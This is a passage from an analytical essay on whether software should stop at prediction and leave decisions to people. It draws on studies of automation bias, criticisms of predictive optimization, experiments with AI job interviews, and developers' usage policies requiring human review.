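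Some programs that predict rulings can also provide legal reasons. Researchers labelled past trade-secret cases with relevant factors, such as whether the parties had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Programs that used these factors predicted between 82 and 88 per cent of outcomes correctly and could cite similar precedents. Bex and Prakken would let a judge use the explanations as she uses a textbook, but they think she should ignore that the prediction came from an accurate program. Their view may be slightly too strict. If a judge reaches a decision and then learns that the program predicted the opposite, she has some reason to check her work, but not yet a reason to change her decision.

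Reasons also make it possible to challenge a decision. If the foundation tells Haruka that she lacks commitment, she can bring in her radios, but she can't do much with a score of 0.2. Job applicants seem to want a person involved for more than the explanation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between hiring systems. The systems varied at random in their error rates, in how much of the decision a person made, and in whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit. Human involvement mattered more to the job seekers than any of the four protections. The experiment measured preferences between imaginary systems, not whether human involvement makes the decisions better.

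### When people adopt the score

The main practical objection to stopping at prediction is that institutions can't separate prediction from judgment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes whether to predict at all, which outcome to predict, and how to measure accuracy as normative choices. Some American courts, for example, use software to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, and the obvious response to a high score is to detain the defendant. Helping people get to court could also reduce missed hearings, but as Wang and colleagues point out in *Against Predictive Optimization*, institutions that focus on prediction tend not to explore such options.

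The proposal partly answers this objection by having people choose the target. But they may not be able to choose well before they see the results. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials discover how much they value one aim against another only by choosing between actual policies. The foundation's committee might agree that need and ability both matter, but find out how much each matters only when it compares two lists of grant winners. The developers would have to show the committee what each target leads to and let it change its mind.

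People can adopt the software's answer while believing that they are deciding for themselves. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two designs of decision software in an online experiment with 290 people. One design recommended an answer, and the other was built for people to test hypotheses themselves. People performed equally well with both, but those who saw recommendations required less evidence before reaching a conclusion, which changed the kinds of mistake they made. Experts were affected as much as novices.

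Accuracy can stay the same despite such a change. Suppose a recruiter reads 200 files and makes 20 mistakes, with or without recommendations. Working alone, she wrongly rejects 10 people and wrongly accepts 10. With recommendations, she wrongly rejects 15 and wrongly accepts 5. She is right 90 per cent of the time either way, but with recommendations 5 more good applicants miss out on an interview.

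Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct biased advice from a simulated AI. They had 528 people screen CVs in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. In each scenario, people had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. The researchers had chosen work histories of similar quality and used names and memberships to suggest each man's race. With no advice, or with unbiased advice, people picked White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Experience of hiring made no difference. People's opinion of the advice affected their choices, but even those who thought it poor or unimportant sometimes followed it.

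Because the candidates were about equally good, people lost little by following the advice, and they might have resisted it more if it had favoured someone clearly worse. But real shortlists often include candidates who are hard to separate, and a consistent bias in the advice can then decide who gets the interview. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

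Both experiments tested recommendations, which the proposal already forbids, so they support stopping at prediction more than they count against it. Neither shows whether a bare probability has the same effect. A committee member who sees 70 per cent beside Haruka's name and 80 per cent beside Sota's may well read the larger number as a recommendation.

Judges often depart from the software, which suggests the opposite worry. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges given a risk tool followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though this overstates the tool's influence because they would have made many of the same decisions without it. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, judges in Virginia relied less over time on a risk tool in sentencing. They also considered things besides risk, including the defendant's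 age, gender and race.

Some of these departures are easier to defend than others. Narayanan notes that judges often override a score for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as the view that young defendants are less to blame. But *Man and machine* also describes longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that prejudice may explain some departures. In Kentucky, a risk tool benefited White defendants more than Black ones because, given the same scores, judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones. Within a county, the two groups gained about equally.

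People who override software usually make worse predictions than the software. In a 2019 experiment, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. In a study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the recommendations, apparently because they were good at picking out useful information the software lacked. Narayanan puts this minority at 10 per cent in one such study.

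These comparisons of judges with software need care because they score a decision as if it were a prediction. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old whom the software rates as slightly too risky to release, because she thinks he is less to blame than an older man would be. If he reoffends, the researchers will count her decision as an error, although she may have agreed with the software about the risk and applied a different standard. To learn whether she predicts badly, they would have to ask her for a probability as well as a decision. Under the proposal, courts would record the probability and the decision separately, which would make such research easier.

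Sellers of these systems can also exploit the limit. Narayanan describes companies that promise full automation and, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring that a person always make the final decision. A customer that bought the software to employ fewer people may have nobody with time to make that decision.

### Objections to predicting at all

Wang and colleagues would object to many systems even if people made the final decision. They criticize using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them on that basis. They imagine a state called West Dakota that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take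 more risks. Those who fail can't appeal effectively, because nobody can explain the decision to them.

To find out whether real systems have similar problems, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They closely examined eight, which predicted reoffending, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of education, loan repayment, suicide, medical risk and life-insurance risk. The table lists the seven objections they tested, with an example of each. The last column covers whether leaving the verdict to a person would help.

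| Objection | Example | Would a human verdict help? |
|---|---|---|
| A good forecast may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, so extra teaching is no use | Yes, if someone asks why the risk is high |
| The label differs from what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Only if the person knows how they differ |
| The records don't match the people scored | In some places that use a pre-trial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data | Only if the person knows the local figures |
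| Lives are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 | Rarely |
| Errors fall unequally on groups | Calibrated scores produce different false-positive rates when base rates differ | Partly, through the choice of cut-off |
| People can't contest the result | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Yes, if the person can overturn it |
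| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own | Rarely |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection against every system, a total of 56 combinations. The evidence was concrete in 22 combinations and partial or circumstantial in the other 34, including all seven for the life-insurance tool. Evidence from a closely related system could count as partial. They attribute many of the gaps to companies' secrecy, which is plausible. Even so, the gaps leave the argument much stronger for criminal courts and child protection than for insurance.

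Critics say that automated prediction systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise. In 2017, the health software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, claiming it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study found that it scored 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the standard version. Even if a doctor had the final say, the decision would still have relied on a poor forecast.

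Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and their customers should have to justify a system before using it, rather than campaigners having to prove that it does harm. They offer 27 questions to guide that justification. A developer with good answers could go ahead, so the proposal is less than a ban.

Tests for fairness between groups can miss these problems. Suppose the hearing-aid firm bought a tool that secretly gave applicants random scores. On average, it would select the same share of group A as of group B, and the same share of the capable people in each, so it would pass an audit of either measure. Narayanan argues that companies that sell hiring tools have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. He knew of no vendor of machine-learning hiring tools that had allowed an independent audit of its product's validity. When journalists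 tested one tool that rated applicants from video, it scored the same recording much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

Narayanan, who also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, has another reason for thinking such tests are too weak. Reporters showed in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Narayanan asks whether detaining people for crimes they might commit would have been just if the rates had been equal. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied this question by asking people to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. They inferred from the answers that even a short detention is a grave harm, and concluded that no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining them even briefly. In terms of the earlier formula,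 a wrong detention does so much harm that the cut-off is higher than any probability the tools can reliably give.

Institutions still have to decide somehow, and the alternatives to automated prediction have faults too. Interviewers also generalise, as Schauer argued, and written rules can be crude. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if nothing better is available, but they think there is often a better option. They suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, much as Carey does for jobs, and written priority categories like those the United States used for Covid-19 vaccines. They also cite evidence that simple formulas, which people can work out by hand, match machine learning on a range of tasks. Sometimes the institution would do better to spend its money on something other than forecasts. If an improved model costs the foundation as much as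 ten grants, the foundation might help more people by funding ten more applicants.

### Decisions that software could make

Limiting automated systems to prediction can also seem too strict. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Narayanan distinguish software that applies written rules, software that learns to copy people's judgements, and software that derives a rule by predicting an outcome. Taken literally, the limit would ban the first and simplest kind. If a licence goes to everyone who scores at least 60 in an exam, a program that reads a score of 64 and issues the licence makes a decision without predicting anything. It's hard to see what an official would add by reading the same score and agreeing.

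Software can also be more consistent than people. The chapter separates two complaints people make when they call a decision arbitrary. One is that the institution applies its rule unevenly, so that an applicant's result depends on who reads the file. The other is that the rule has no good basis, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes. Automation can fix the first problem but does not by itself fix the second, because a program can apply a baseless rule consistently.

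Human judgement may also be less individual than its defenders suppose. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites 2001 research that analysed British bail decisions as short sequences of yes-or-no questions. If judges already work this way, a court could publish the questions and let people argue about them. The paper also lists reasons for letting a person override a rule, including mistakes in the data and unusual facts that the rule doesn't cover. Some people also regard a human decision as morally better or more legitimate, regardless of its accuracy.

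Automating a written rule has its own risks. Programmers may misread the rule or settle its ambiguities without the authority to do so. Over about 20 years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty accounting software. Even a correct rule can fail in a case nobody foresaw. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who came across a photo of a Black child in a White family, with a caption saying that no home is complete without a pet. She couldn't get it removed, because the rules didn't cover an insult that depended on the picture and the words together. People were already applying the rules in that case, so requiring a human decision would have helped only if that person could also depart from them.

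Software that copies human judgements is harder to defend. In essay marking, for example, it can reduce differences between examiners. But it might learn to give higher marks for long words, because good writers tend to use them, without assessing whether the argument makes sense.

The best recent evidence for giving software a larger role comes from interviewing. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and a further group could choose between them. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, so if human interviews led to 100 offers, the same number of AI interviews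 would lead to 112.

Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes an earlier summary that reported 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more still there after 30 days. These figures are close, so those who started were about as likely to stay whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The company found more people who could do the job, and those it hired were no less productive. Professional recruiters had not expected this. The transcripts suggest that the AI's interviews were more consistent across applicants and brought out more relevant information.

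According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Still, nearly four in five of the applicants who had a choice opted for the AI.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a similar advantage in hiring for junior technical jobs. Finalists chosen with the help of reports on AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from their CVs. An interview usually reveals more than a CV, so this comparison doesn't show that AI is better than people at interviewing, and passing another interview is not the same as doing well at work.

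Software doesn't make the final decision in either study. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, it collected evidence, which people judged by their own standard. It didn't predict anyone's performance or choose anyone. The results therefore support letting software do more than predict, but not letting it decide. They also suggest that the quality of the evidence can matter as much as who makes the final decision.

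### What the answer depends on

Software can reasonably give the verdict when people have agreed on a standard and the facts are easy to check. The licence exam meets this condition, as long as someone can correct a wrongly recorded mark. The foundation's grants don't, because its committee still disagrees about how to weigh need against ability, and a program that chose the recipients would have to apply somebody's view.

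When the standard is unsettled, a human verdict is valuable only if the person giving it has something to contribute and enough time to do so. A judge who has heard a defendant speak may know things that aren't in the file, but a recruiter who spends a few seconds on each CV, with a score printed at the top, probably doesn't. If the hearing-aid firm wants its recruiters to decide, it could have them read an application and write down their view before they see any forecast.

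The forecast also has to be relevant to the decision, and a risk score doesn't show who would benefit from help. In Narayanan's example, one student may drop out because he is struggling and another because he plans to start a company. A college that can't tell them apart should find out why students leave before it buys a better prediction of which students will leave.

More serious decisions need stronger justification. Wang and colleagues contrast pre-trial detention with a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. A wrong prediction by the agency does its customers almost no harm, and they can book elsewhere, whereas a defendant can't choose another court. Wang and colleagues also think that imposing a burden, such as detention, needs more justification than allocating an opportunity, such as a university place. Haruka may be able to apply to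 other foundations, but if they all use the same model, she has less choice than it seems.

Finally, someone has to be able to notice mistakes and correct them. Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, set four conditions for relying on a model that nobody can explain, on the strength of its results alone:

- its users can compare its new predictions with what happens
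- they can change it quickly enough to be useful
- they can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime
- they can accept a model that may conflict with their own beliefs about the subject

A shopping site that recommends products usually meets all four conditions. Its operators soon see what people buy, and a bad suggestion does little harm. The foundation has to wait years to see who becomes an engineer, and it never learns what the people it rejected would have done with a grant. Rodu and Baiocchi add that the answer depends on whose interests count. One wrong rejection in ten might be acceptable to the foundation's accountants but not to the rejected applicants.

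### What AI developers require

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic restrict what their customers may do with a model's answers. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have prohibited customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas such as education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, migration and essential government services. Like the AI Act, the policies forbid using only a person's traits or profile to predict that they will commit a crime.

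Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires someone with suitable training or experience to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone uses it to make a decision about a person. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the person affected must also be told that AI was involved. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and its high-risk areas include housing and employment. An earlier *Usage policy update* applied such requirements only when consumers would see the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. The current rules cover anyone who uses the products to make such recommendations.

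Under the new policy, producing a credit score for use in lending decisions counts as a high-risk recommendation. As in the SCHUFA ruling, a company that supplies only the score is still subject to the rules. In criminal justice, Anthropic goes further and forbids customers from using its models to make or suggest decisions about arrest, charges, sentencing or early release.

Outside such areas, neither company requires its models to stop at prediction. The hearing-aid firm could ask Claude which of two applicants to hire, as long as a qualified person reviewed the answer and the firm told the applicants it had used AI. But the people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were free to reject every recommendation, and most of their choices still followed the bias. Anthropic's policy doesn't include a test for whether a review is meaningful. The firm could test its reviewers by giving them old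 applications with some deliberately bad recommendations mixed in and counting how many of those they reject.
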